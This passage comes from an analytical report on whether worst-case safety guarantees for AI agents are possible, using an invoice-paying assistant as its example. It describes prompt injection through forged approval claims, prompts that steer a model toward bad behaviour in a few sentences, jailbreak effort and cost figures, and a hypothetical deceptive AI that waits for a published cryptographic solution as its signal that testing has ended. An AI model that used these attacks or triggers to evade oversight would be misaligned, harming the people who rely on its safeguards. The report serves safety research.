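Some firms will still want the original promise that the assistant will make no unauthorised payment, whether or not it could have known. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a small theorem about such demands. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Nothing in the text is suspicious, and the request is legitimate only if the department head really did approve the refund. An agent that ignores all such claims will also refuse refunds that were approved.

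Write w for the true state of the world. What the agent observes in w has a verified part, such as the result of a signature check, and an unverified part, such as a claim in an email. Together they include everything available to the agent when it decides, including its memory and the history of the exchange. Now suppose there are two states, w⁺ and w⁻, with these properties:

- Paying is right in w⁺ and wrong in w⁻.
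- In w⁻, an attacker has produced the unverified part without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
- The agent observes exactly the same thing in both.

The policy depends only on what the agent observes, so it pays with the same probability p in both states. Its chances of error are

> wrongly paying in w⁻: p
>
> wrongly refusing in w⁺: 1 − p

These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A policy that never randomises is certain to be wrong in one of the two states. More training or intelligence makes no difference, since the proof relies only on the fact that identical observations lead the agent to identical behaviour.

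Suppose the office assistant gets 2,000 payment requests a month, of which 20 are forgeries. Its checks correctly identify 95% of each kind, which is 1,881 of the 1,980 genuine requests and 19 of the 20 forgeries. That leaves 99 genuine requests and one forgery, which the assistant cannot tell apart from anything it can observe. If it pays each of these 100 with probability p, on average it pays p forgeries and holds back 99(1 − p) genuine requests. Paying all 100 lets the forgery through, and paying none leaves 99 suppliers waiting. At p = 1/2, the assistant has an even chance of paying the forgery and still holds back about 50 genuine requests on average.

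Randomising doesn't save money either. If a paid forgery costs the firm L and a held invoice costs it c, the expected cost is

> pL + 99(1 − p)c

This is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. Holding everything is cheaper than holding nothing whenever L is more than 99 times c. If a forgery loses the firm $50,000 and each held invoice takes $20 of staff time, holding everything costs $1,980, compared with a $50,000 loss from holding nothing.

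The theorem counts refusing a genuine request as an error, but a worst-case safety guarantee does not. An assistant that holds all 100 doubtful requests never pays a forgery, and it still pays 95% of the genuine invoices without help. Most firms would find that useful. In this example, the theorem shows how much usefulness the firm must give up for safety, and that loss is acceptable.

If the guarantee has to cover a wider range of situations, there may be no useful policy that meets it. The arithmetic depends on the assistant's checks always being right about the requests they settle. If the range includes situations in which a thief holds the finance director's signing key, any properly signed request could be a forgery with the same signature, amount and account number as a genuine one. To be safe in all of those situations, the assistant has to hold all 1,980 genuine requests.

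The same problem arises with any other check that could fail in a situation the guarantee covers. Almost no assistant that acts on what other people tell it can satisfy a guarantee that covers every situation consistent with the input and forbids an outcome that depends on facts the input doesn't reveal. Whoever writes the guarantee can explicitly exclude cases involving stolen keys, or forbid something that can be determined from the input, such as a payment without a valid signature.

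Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are more cautious than their title suggests, and say that their theorem does not prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm decides whether an action is appropriate. More verification can remove a pair. For example, if a trusted verifier correctly tells the agent whether a payment is appropriate, the agent observes different things in the two states, so the theorem no longer applies to them.

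Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian still expect the problem to grow as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can keep inventing new contexts and each kind of check covers only some of them. This argument is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Whether to pay an invoice depends on a few facts about who agreed to what, and a signature can establish those facts as long as the signing key is secure. But they also describe an email that asks an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the firm may lose the account. No signature can show whether the client is really about to leave. In their attack experiments, a second AI model repeatedly rewrote emails, which often got assistants built on leading models to send messages the user had not authorised. The experiments tested only those assistants, so the results are not evidence about how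 well the best possible assistant would do.

### Models that sample their outputs

A more literal objection comes from the way language models produce text. A model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If token i has score s_i and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

> P(token i) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_V))

A language model that uses softmax gives every token some chance of coming next, because e raised to any power is positive. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every sequence has some chance too, including an instruction to pay a forged invoice. There is therefore no input for which such a model will literally never write that instruction.

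The tokens in an instruction to pay are not equally unlikely. After the model has written the first few, the rest may follow almost automatically. The probability of the whole instruction is then much closer to that of the first wrong token than to 10^−180, the negligible probability it would have if it were 30 tokens long and each token had a probability of one in a million.

Developers can also make the probability exactly zero. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the token with the highest score. With nucleus sampling, it draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, so every other token has zero probability. Rounding can have a similar effect by accident, because an ordinary 32-bit number cannot represent a positive value much below 10^−45. A separate payment program that requires a signature stops the instruction however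 likely the model was to write it. The softmax argument therefore rules out a literal guarantee of "never" for the model's raw output, but a firm can still have one for the whole system.

Where some randomness remains in a system's behavior, the tolerated probability of failure in each situation must account for how often the system acts. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how an AI system could misbehave with a constant probability that is too low to show up in training but high enough to cause a catastrophe eventually, since deployment usually lasts far longer than training. If the probability is one in ten million per action, a test of 100,000 actions has a 99% chance of finding no failures. Over 100 million actions in deployment, the chance of at least one failure is above 99.99%.

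The Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate such probabilities without having to find a failing input. In one example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If the model has an internal feature behind each of the 20, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, the estimated probability that all 20 are active together is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.

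The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the features are independent, and in the experiments the Center reports, its methods had not beaten importance sampling, a standard technique that tries rare cases more often and corrects for having done so. The result is also a probability over some distribution of inputs, so it supports an average-case claim. Like Christiano, the Center assumes that a useful model which never sets off the detector is there to be found. (In an appendix it relaxes this to "almost never".)

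A tiny probability on ordinary inputs is little comfort if some other input makes the same output likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that such an input exists whenever training has made a bad behaviour rare without removing it altogether. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

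> P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the share of the bad source before the model has read anything. A prompt changes the shares. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds in favour of the bad source are

> α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the prompt is far more typical of the bad source than of the good one, the bad source becomes more probable, and the model continues the text as that source would. For the invoice assistant, such a prompt might be a long email thread in which one colleague after another approves dubious bills.

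The theorem has three conditions. The share α must be greater than zero. The bad source must go on behaving badly, on average, whatever the prompt. And the two sources must stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from the bad source adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1 and write γ for a negative score that the bad source never exceeds on average. Under these conditions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

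> (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

This is alarming because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If α is one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. If further training makes the bad source another billion times rarer, the attacker needs only about four more sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds between one and two sentences.

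Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat, a small model from 2023. They could not extract a bad source from inside the model, so they trained a copy to display an undesirable trait and used the copy's text as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. Starting with a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, but an office assistant that could read only five sentences would not be very useful.

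The mixture assumes very little, since anyone can split a distribution into two parts. The other conditions are much stronger, and a model need not satisfy them. For example, a model could write a bad sentence with probability one in a million regardless of everything that came before, so no prompt would make bad sentences more likely. A source that kept producing bad sentences would have a share α in this model that shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a useful model could keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on every input.

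The theorem describes a real danger for models that have learned to imitate many kinds of writer and rely on the prompt to determine which kind to imitate. Wolf and colleagues point out that greedy decoding and nucleus sampling don't prevent this, because the prompt makes the bad tokens the likely ones. They leave aside methods that adjust a model's internal states while it runs. The theorem is about the text a model writes, so it doesn't apply to a payment program that ignores the text and checks for a signature.

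### Refusing, stopping and asking

A system that never acts satisfies any guarantee that forbids only things the system itself does. For example, an assistant that never pays anybody makes no unauthorised payments. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules but treats some things that Claude should never do as hard constraints. A model can respect any number of such constraints at once by declining to act, as long as they only forbid actions.

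So anyone who calls the guarantee impossible must mean that safety conflicts with usefulness, and we can't assess that claim until somebody says how useful the system must be. The invoice assistant, for example, might have to pay 95% of genuine invoices within two working days.

The usefulness requirement is an average over the requests that the firm normally receives, while the safety requirement applies to the whole range of inputs. Very wide guarantees are therefore easier to satisfy than they look, because refusing an input makes the assistant less useful only if genuine business also produces that input. A developer can add any number of outlandish inputs that nobody will ever send, and the best safe assistant can refuse them all and remain just as useful. Adding one more way for a forgery to look exactly like an ordinary invoice, however, may make that assistant much less useful.

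Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an agent that refuses everything ambiguous may stay secure but become less helpful, and that benchmarks focused on violations do not measure this loss of helpfulness.

A good design therefore gives the system a fallback action that it can safely take whenever it is unsure. For most invoices, the assistant can hold the payment and ask the bookkeeper, who phones the supplier on a known number. The answer also gives the assistant new information, so it can distinguish between two situations that looked the same before it asked.

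Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyzed how well an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking for help. In their model, the agent sees an input at each of T steps and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

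This standard is strict because it multiplies the chances of getting through each step safely. Suppose the agent's risk at each step is 1/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. This agent would meet an ordinary learning theory guarantee, which limits the average error. But with 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of getting through all of them safely is about 2 × 10^−44.

The agent never finds out how risky its own actions were, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that these answers carry over between similar inputs. If the agent takes the action that the mentor recommended for a slightly different input, the loss of safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. They prove that, despite this assumption, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even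 when the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

The outlook is better when the mentor follows a rule from a class that is simple enough to learn, because Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero as T grows. A class qualifies, for example, if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on a learner who knows the class. Some very simple rules fail this test, such as approving every invoice below a secret amount. An adversary who can choose amounts with unlimited precision can always put the next invoice in the range that the learner is still unsure about. The algorithm still works for such rules if the adversary can choose only a reasonably spread-out distribution of invoices, from which the exact amount is drawn at random.

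These results compare the agent with its mentor over the long run. If the bookkeeper falls for a certain kind of forgery, the assistant may learn to fall for it too. Regret close to zero also still allows an occasional disaster.

On the other hand, a firm may not need its assistant to stop asking. Questions about 100 of the 2,000 requests every month would never become rarer, so Plaut and colleagues would not count this assistant as self-sufficient. But at ten minutes each, the questions take less than 17 hours of a bookkeeper's month. (Their theorem doesn't show that any particular steady rate is enough to be safe.)

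Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor always answers before the agent has to act. But in Christiano's model the agent has no time to ask the oracle once it is at work, and many real systems are in that position at least some of the time. Stopping may be no better, since a car that halts whenever it is unsure is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, even if it is safe in a car park. The Alignment Research Center notes that blocking an AI system's output could be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback.

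In cases like these, the guarantee can be impossible to meet. Suppose it forbids a firm's assistant both to pay a forged bill and to let the firm's insurance lapse. An hour before the deadline, an email asks for the premium and gives a new account number, and nobody answers the phone at the insurer or in the finance department. A forged request would look the same as a genuine one, so the assistant pays with the same probability p in either situation. It therefore pays a fraudster with probability p if the request is forged, and loses the insurance with probability 1 − p if the request is genuine. Every policy breaks the guarantee with a probability of at least one half in one of the two situations, and refusing to act no longer helps because the insurance would lapse. The firm has to solve this problem before the email arrives, either by dropping one of the two prohibitions or by paying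 its premiums weeks early.

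## Limiting the range to inputs an adversary could construct

A firm that cannot get a guarantee for every possible email may still get one that covers only the inputs a particular kind of thief could produce. Its threat model might be an outsider who can send emails for a month but has no signing key and no copy of the model.

Any attacker can get lucky, so the formula has to allow for chance. Somebody who emails random text to the assistant has a tiny probability of hitting on an input that makes it fail. The guarantee therefore ranges over attackers and tolerates a small probability of success, δ:

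> for every attacker A within the threat model, Pr[ A produces an input on which π produces F ] ≤ δ

Nobody has to estimate how common attacks are, because the probability reflects only the attacker's luck.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as computing power. For any text, there is a fast program that simply prints it, so if an input counted as constructible whenever some fast program outputs it, every input would count, even though the attacker may have no way of knowing which program to write.

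Narrowing the range in this way does nothing about forgeries that look exactly like genuine invoices, since those cost almost nothing to produce.

### Goals, knowledge and who moves first

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out the choices involved in defining a threat model. They write about classifiers, but most of the choices also apply to agents.

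An attack is *targeted* if the attacker needs one particular error and *untargeted* if any error is enough. A thief who needs the assistant to pay a particular bank account is making a targeted attack, while a vandal who just wants it to make any wrong payment is making an untargeted one. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker needs the model to make an error at all. If a thief can get the money more easily by phoning the bookkeeper, a guarantee about the assistant's inputs does not cover the main danger.

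In the *white-box* setting, the attacker knows the model's internals and its training data. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results, perhaps a limited number of times. For example, an outsider has to send the firm a real email for each attempt, and the firm may block the sender after the first few, while a thief with a copy of the model can make millions of attempts in private.

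The range of inputs also depends on whether the attacker or the developer moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the developer trains the model, the method's outputs form a fixed distribution that the developer can sample and train on. If the developer goes first, the attacker can design inputs for the finished model, so the model has to withstand every method the threat model allows. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers left the order unclear. Some proposed detectors recognised the attacks that existed at the time, but Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors with attacks that took them into account.

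Spam filtering is a repeated game in which each side responds to the other's last move, and losing one round is acceptable. A worst-case guarantee is for cases where even one loss is unacceptable, so it has to assume that the attacker moves last.

### Five sets of inputs

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces, which are sets of inputs the attacker may submit. The invoice examples in the last column were added for this report.

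| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random genuine input with changes that no person can detect | None that they found compelling | A supplier's real invoice with invisible characters added |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random genuine input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter | A real invoice in a new layout, for the same goods |
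| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Innocent-sounding audio that makes a voice assistant buy something | A forged invoice that a bookkeeper would accept |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a given payload | Spam that still delivers its advertisement, or malware that still works | Any email that contains the thief's account number |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Any text |

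In the first two rows, the attacker has to start from an input drawn at random. Real attackers can usually choose their starting input or write one from scratch.

Which row applies depends on the surroundings as well as the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the audio for the voice assistant has to sound innocent only if someone is in the room to hear it. Similarly, the thief needs a plausible forged invoice only while a bookkeeper reads every email that the assistant acts on. If the bookkeeper stops reading them, gibberish would work too, so the firm needs a guarantee over a much larger set of inputs, even though the thief and the model are the same.

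### Guarantees against small changes

Most research on defences at the time fitted none of these rows well. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random genuine image and may change it by at most ε, under a simple measure such as the largest change to any pixel. They could not find a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow these rules.

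Small numerical changes are also a poor stand-in for changes people don't notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it is a large change by the usual measures.

Papers often gave the example of an attacker who makes self-driving cars crash by subtly altering a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that it would be easier to knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. Another example was a cheque whose altered image makes a bank's software read a larger amount. The bank would reverse that transaction as soon as a teller looked at the image, so an ordinary forgery might suit the criminal better.

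An attacker can also submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences raised the error rate on such inputs, which made this attack easier. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended image classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

A guarantee against small changes may offer little protection against other kinds of change. To show this, Gilmer and colleagues attacked what was then the best defence for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They changed only unimportant background pixels, by any amount, so the digit stayed legible. The defended model got every altered image wrong. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, caused an error after a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the model.

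The old rules allowed only small changes to an input because a small enough change leaves the right answer the same, so a computer can score the result without asking a person. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who disagreed with parts of the paper's argument, had helped to introduce the rules as a toy problem. He hoped that solutions would generalise, but according to the paper, they seem not to have done so.

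Researchers who prove properties of networks still mostly work with small changes to inputs, as in the annual competition for network verifiers, while those who test language models have since moved to attackers with realistic goals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how well safeguards hold against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, in one message or over a whole conversation. It takes its attacks from public competitions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests, among other things, whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work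 and how easy they are to use.

In the table's terms, these attackers are content-constrained, meaning they can write anything that gets them the dangerous help. This answers most of the 2018 criticism. But the tests measure how hard it was for these attackers to succeed, and they don't prove anything about attacks that nobody tried. For now, there are no proofs for realistic attackers, since the existing ones mostly assume unrealistic attackers.

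### A trigger nobody can produce

A failing input can be very rare and still easy to construct. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial dataset on which a model made fewer than one error in 100 million ordinary inputs, yet an attacker could reliably find its errors. A guarantee limited to inputs an adversary could construct therefore excludes rare failures only if they are also hard to find.

For an extreme case, take an invoice assistant that can run code and that has one hidden rule:

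> pay the fraudulent invoice if the email contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N

Here N is a 2,048-bit number, about 617 digits long, that somebody made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can multiply two candidate numbers and compare the result with N in a tiny fraction of a second, but finding the primes from N is much harder. Hall explains in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that RSA encryption relies on this difference.

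Quick tests can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors, so we know that failing emails exist. The assistant therefore violates the all-input guarantee. But an outsider who cannot factor N cannot write any of those emails, so the assistant may satisfy a guarantee over constructible inputs.

The Alignment Research Center instead uses a logical formula as the trigger. The formula is a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the imaginary system acts catastrophically whenever an input meets all of them. Each condition names up to three variables and holds if at least one has the required value, for example "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs. Checking one input is quick, but for the hardest formulas, every known method of finding one that meets every condition takes time that grows exponentially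 with the number of variables.

With this puzzle, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a failing input exists, and therefore whether the guarantee over all inputs is true. The guarantee over inputs an adversary could construct can hold either way.

It also matters where the puzzle came from. A dishonest trainer who picked the two primes and multiplied them to get N can set off the trigger at will, much as with the compressed networks that had a planted secret. According to the Center, a formula's origin also affects estimates of risk. An auditor can reasonably estimate how likely a random input is to solve a randomly drawn formula from the average over all such formulas, but that estimate may be badly wrong if training selected the formula because it has many solutions.

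The smaller range lets a sound system pass despite a known exception, but it does not necessarily make a guarantee easier to prove. Proving that outsiders cannot make this assistant fail requires showing that every failing email contains the factors of N, which means proving that the assistant behaves safely on all other emails. That is almost the same as proving it safe on every email. For a real language model, nobody can show that triggering any failure requires solving a hard problem, and the usual evidence that failures are hard to construct is that people have looked for them without success.

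### What became possible in September 2026

If a guarantee covers only the inputs an adversary could construct, its range can grow while the system stays the same. Factoring gives an unusually clear record of this, because the company behind RSA published a list of challenge numbers in 1991 and people have been factoring them ever since.

From 2020, the factoring record was RSA-250, an 829-bit number with 250 digits that took a team several months to factor on thousands of computers. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260, which has 862 bits (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Weis used idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

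So an assistant with the 862-bit number as its trigger could have passed in August and failed in September. Even an unskilled attacker could have made it fail. Lu posted a 130-digit factor on social media, and dividing RSA-260 by that number gives the other one. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints in full both factors of the number it is named after. After the announcements, anyone could copy and paste either trigger, which had previously taken a huge computation to produce. A threat model that gives the attacker a computing budget therefore has to include everything that people with bigger budgets may publish.

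The public record also lags behind what is possible. Hall reports that, according to a Cognition engineer, RSA-260 may have taken seven months to factor. If so, the work was well under way while the record still stood at 829 bits. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take only about three times as much computation. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Many organisations already had that much hardware in August but lacked the software, which Claude adapted from existing programs.

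A large enough margin would have survived all this. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics, and estimates that a 2,048-bit number is still about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896. At Weis's rate, that would take about a trillion GPU-years. But the estimate extrapolates from the best publicly known factoring method, and somebody may find a better one. Setting a margin for new ideas is much harder than setting one for faster computers, which we can base on past trends.

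Nobody can look up what the best attacker could do last month with an ordinary weakness in a language model, because most triggers, unlike some mathematical problems, have no public record of the best results so far.

### When the world searches harder than the developer

Before release, developers usually search for inputs that make the model fail themselves, then train the model on what they find. Christiano (2018) gives a simple illustration of why this may not be enough. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, the 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years.

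If 10,000 people share the search after release, they will find about 13 more failures than a developer working alone would in the same time, because 10,000 is about 2^13.3. The 33rd failure would take one searcher 272 years, but 10,000 searchers can find it in ten days. To remove those 13 failures before release, the developer would have to do 10,000 times as much searching.

The illustration assumes that search time grows exponentially with the number of failures found, but slower growth would be worse for the developer. If reaching the Nth failure took N² seconds, one searcher would find about 1,000 failures in 12 days, and 10,000 searchers would find about 100,000 in the same time. The illustration also leaves out a possible benefit to the developer, since training against one failure may remove others like it.

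The Alignment Research Center likewise expects that some users will search with more resources than the developer did. It suggests treating the testers as a random process and estimating how likely they were to find a failure, even if they found none. A team with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a failure will probably report none, but at least one of thousands of similar teams will probably find one.

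### Redwood's experiment

In 2022, the research organisation Redwood Research measured how much more effort an attacker needs after this kind of training, in a project Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues took a language model that added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and trained a filter to block any added sentence in which a character suffered a new physical injury. The filter failed if it let such a sentence through.

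In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler followed Christiano in dividing alignment into the problems of judging whether an AI system's actions are good and avoiding catastrophes. The first problem was small in the story task because ordinary readers can recognise an injury.

Contractors wrote passages that fooled the filter, another language model paraphrased them, and the contractors then wrote more with a tool that suggested which words to change. Redwood retrained the filter after each round, eventually on nearly 19,000 passages from these attacks. These are the average times that contractors then needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

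| | Original filter | After training on the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The filters performed almost identically on ordinary passages. In a random sample of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 of them injurious, every version missed two or three. Testing the original filter on random passages would have revealed about one failure per 50,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one in 15 minutes.

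Doubling the search time is a real but small gain, equal on Christiano's scale to removing a single failure. The times also depend on who is attacking. The contractors tended to find borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied a character had died, whereas Redwood's own researchers used the tool to find more serious failures. Attacks on the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures had probably been there from the start.

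The filter had only 304 million parameters, so the minutes themselves are history. The method of measuring attackers' effort has lasted better.

### Attacker effort against deployed safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. These override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in the later of two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

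The effort needed to break a model's safeguards varies with the kind of harm, so no single figure captures how secure a model is. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation, and Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also notes that protection varies from company to company.

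Others measure the attacker's effort in money. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried. A threat model that limits attackers to $1,000 would therefore include both successful attacks. The results don't show what a richer or more inventive attacker would need to jailbreak the other two models.

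In Gray Swan's figures from November 2026, the chance that a single attempt would break a model's chemical weapons safeguard was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. They probably aren't independent, because some attacks may work nearly every time and others never. An attacker who knows which attacks work therefore needs far fewer attempts, while other attackers may need more.

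All of these figures can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may replace hours of expert work with computing costs. In November it published a case study of how the choice of attack in an evaluation can lead to misleading claims about monitors, the systems that watch an AI for bad behaviour. Gilmer and colleagues had described the same problem with image classifiers, where later and better attacks showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their papers had reported. One team took seven hours with the methods it had, so a cleverer attacker may need less.

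A firm also can't simply apply these numbers to its invoice assistant, because they mostly concern users who want dangerous help and can talk to the model directly. A fraudster wants a payment, can only send emails and may never see the replies.

### When no outsider is to blame

One objection to this range is that an input can reach the system without an attacker producing it. The factors of RSA-896 are now on a public web page. If they were the assistant's trigger, it would fail when an employee forwarded a newsletter that printed them, even though nobody meant any harm.

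The Alignment Research Center describes a more deliberate version. A malign system that pretends to be harmless during training needs a way to tell when testing is over, and it might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve later. The testers cannot produce the solution because nobody has it yet, so the system passes every test they can run. Once somebody publishes the solution, the system can recognise it and act. A guarantee limited to inputs an outsider could construct in one month would be true when the developer wrote it, but would not protect against a solution published a year later.

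This hypothetical case requires a system that plans well ahead and correctly predicts which puzzles people will solve. The Center hopes to address it by estimating risk using everything the AI system knows, including any knowledge of which inputs it will meet. The Center does not yet have a method for this.

The system may also construct the input itself. An agent that runs for months with plenty of computing power could solve a puzzle that no outside attacker could, then read the answer in its own notes. The threat model can count the system and its copies among the adversaries, with full access to their own weights and all the computing power they can get. This adds little to the range for a weak assistant, but if the system can out-compute its developer, the range may grow to include nearly everything the developer hoped to exclude.

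Accidents need separate treatment, because how hard an input is to find doesn't determine how likely it is to turn up by chance. A random 130-digit number has less than one chance in 10^129 of being a factor of RSA-260, so the factors will never turn up by accident. But suppose the assistant fails on a particular combination of 40 details, each of which has an independent 50% chance of appearing in any email. An attacker who doesn't know the combination and sends 1,000 emails a day for a month has about one chance in 37 million of hitting it. If all the firms that use the assistant together receive a billion emails a day, the combination should come up about three times in ten years.

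## Limiting the range to situations a bounded system can reach

A guarantee over reachable situations covers every situation that some sequence of events in deployment can produce, even an accident that needs 40 details to coincide. It leaves out inputs that a tester could type but that deployment never produces. This range works best for systems whose state can be described by a few quantities that change by known rules, and control engineers have long used it for aircraft and robots.

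### Computing the reachable set

The calculation begins with the states in which the system may start. It also needs the policy and a list of disturbances, meaning everything the surroundings may do that the system does not control, such as a gust of wind or a dropped connection. Write S₀ for the starting states, D for the allowed disturbances and f for the rule that gives the next state. The policy's action in state s is π(s). Then

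> R₀ = S₀
>
> R₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Rₖ plus every state f(s, π(s), d), for s in Rₖ and d in D

Each round adds the states reachable in one more step. Once a round adds no new states, no later round can either, so the set is complete. The guarantee holds if the set contains no forbidden states.

Suppose the small payment program between the invoice assistant and the bank receives an invoice with a valid signed approval. It sends the money, then marks the invoice as paid. If nothing goes wrong, there are three reachable states: nothing sent, sent but not yet marked, and sent and marked. If we allow one kind of disturbance, a crash between sending and marking, the program restarts, finds the invoice unmarked and pays again. Another crash leads to a third payment, and the calculation of reachable states never finishes, because every few rounds add a state with one more payment. The program never pays without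 a signed approval, but the firm can still pay the same bill more than once.

The fix is to mark the invoice first and send money only immediately after writing the mark. If the program crashes between the two steps, it finds the mark when it restarts and asks the bookkeeper whether the money was sent. No reachable state then includes more than one payment, however often the program crashes.

### A braking vehicle

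Speed and position vary continuously, so nobody can list a vehicle's reachable states one by one. Engineers instead look for an *inductive invariant*, a set that contains every starting state and that no allowed step leaves. The system can never get out of such a set, so everything reachable must lie inside it. The set may also contain many states that never arise, which does no harm as long as none of them is forbidden. (The statement that a routine has copied at most N bytes, in the earlier buffer example, works in the same way.)

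Consider a delivery vehicle that travels at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, and must never hit a stationary obstacle. Its brakes act 0.5 seconds after its sensors detect something. On a dry road they slow it by 5 m/s every second, and on a wet road by only 2.5 m/s. The stopping distances are

> dry: 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 m
>
> wet: 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 + 20 = 25 m

If the sensors can detect an obstacle 20 m away, the vehicle stops with 5 m to spare on a dry road but hits the obstacle at 5 m/s on a wet one.

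To prove the dry case with an invariant, write g for the gap to the obstacle, v for the speed, r for the time left before the brakes act, and a for the weakest braking that the road allows. The invariant is

> g ≥ v × r + v² / (2a)

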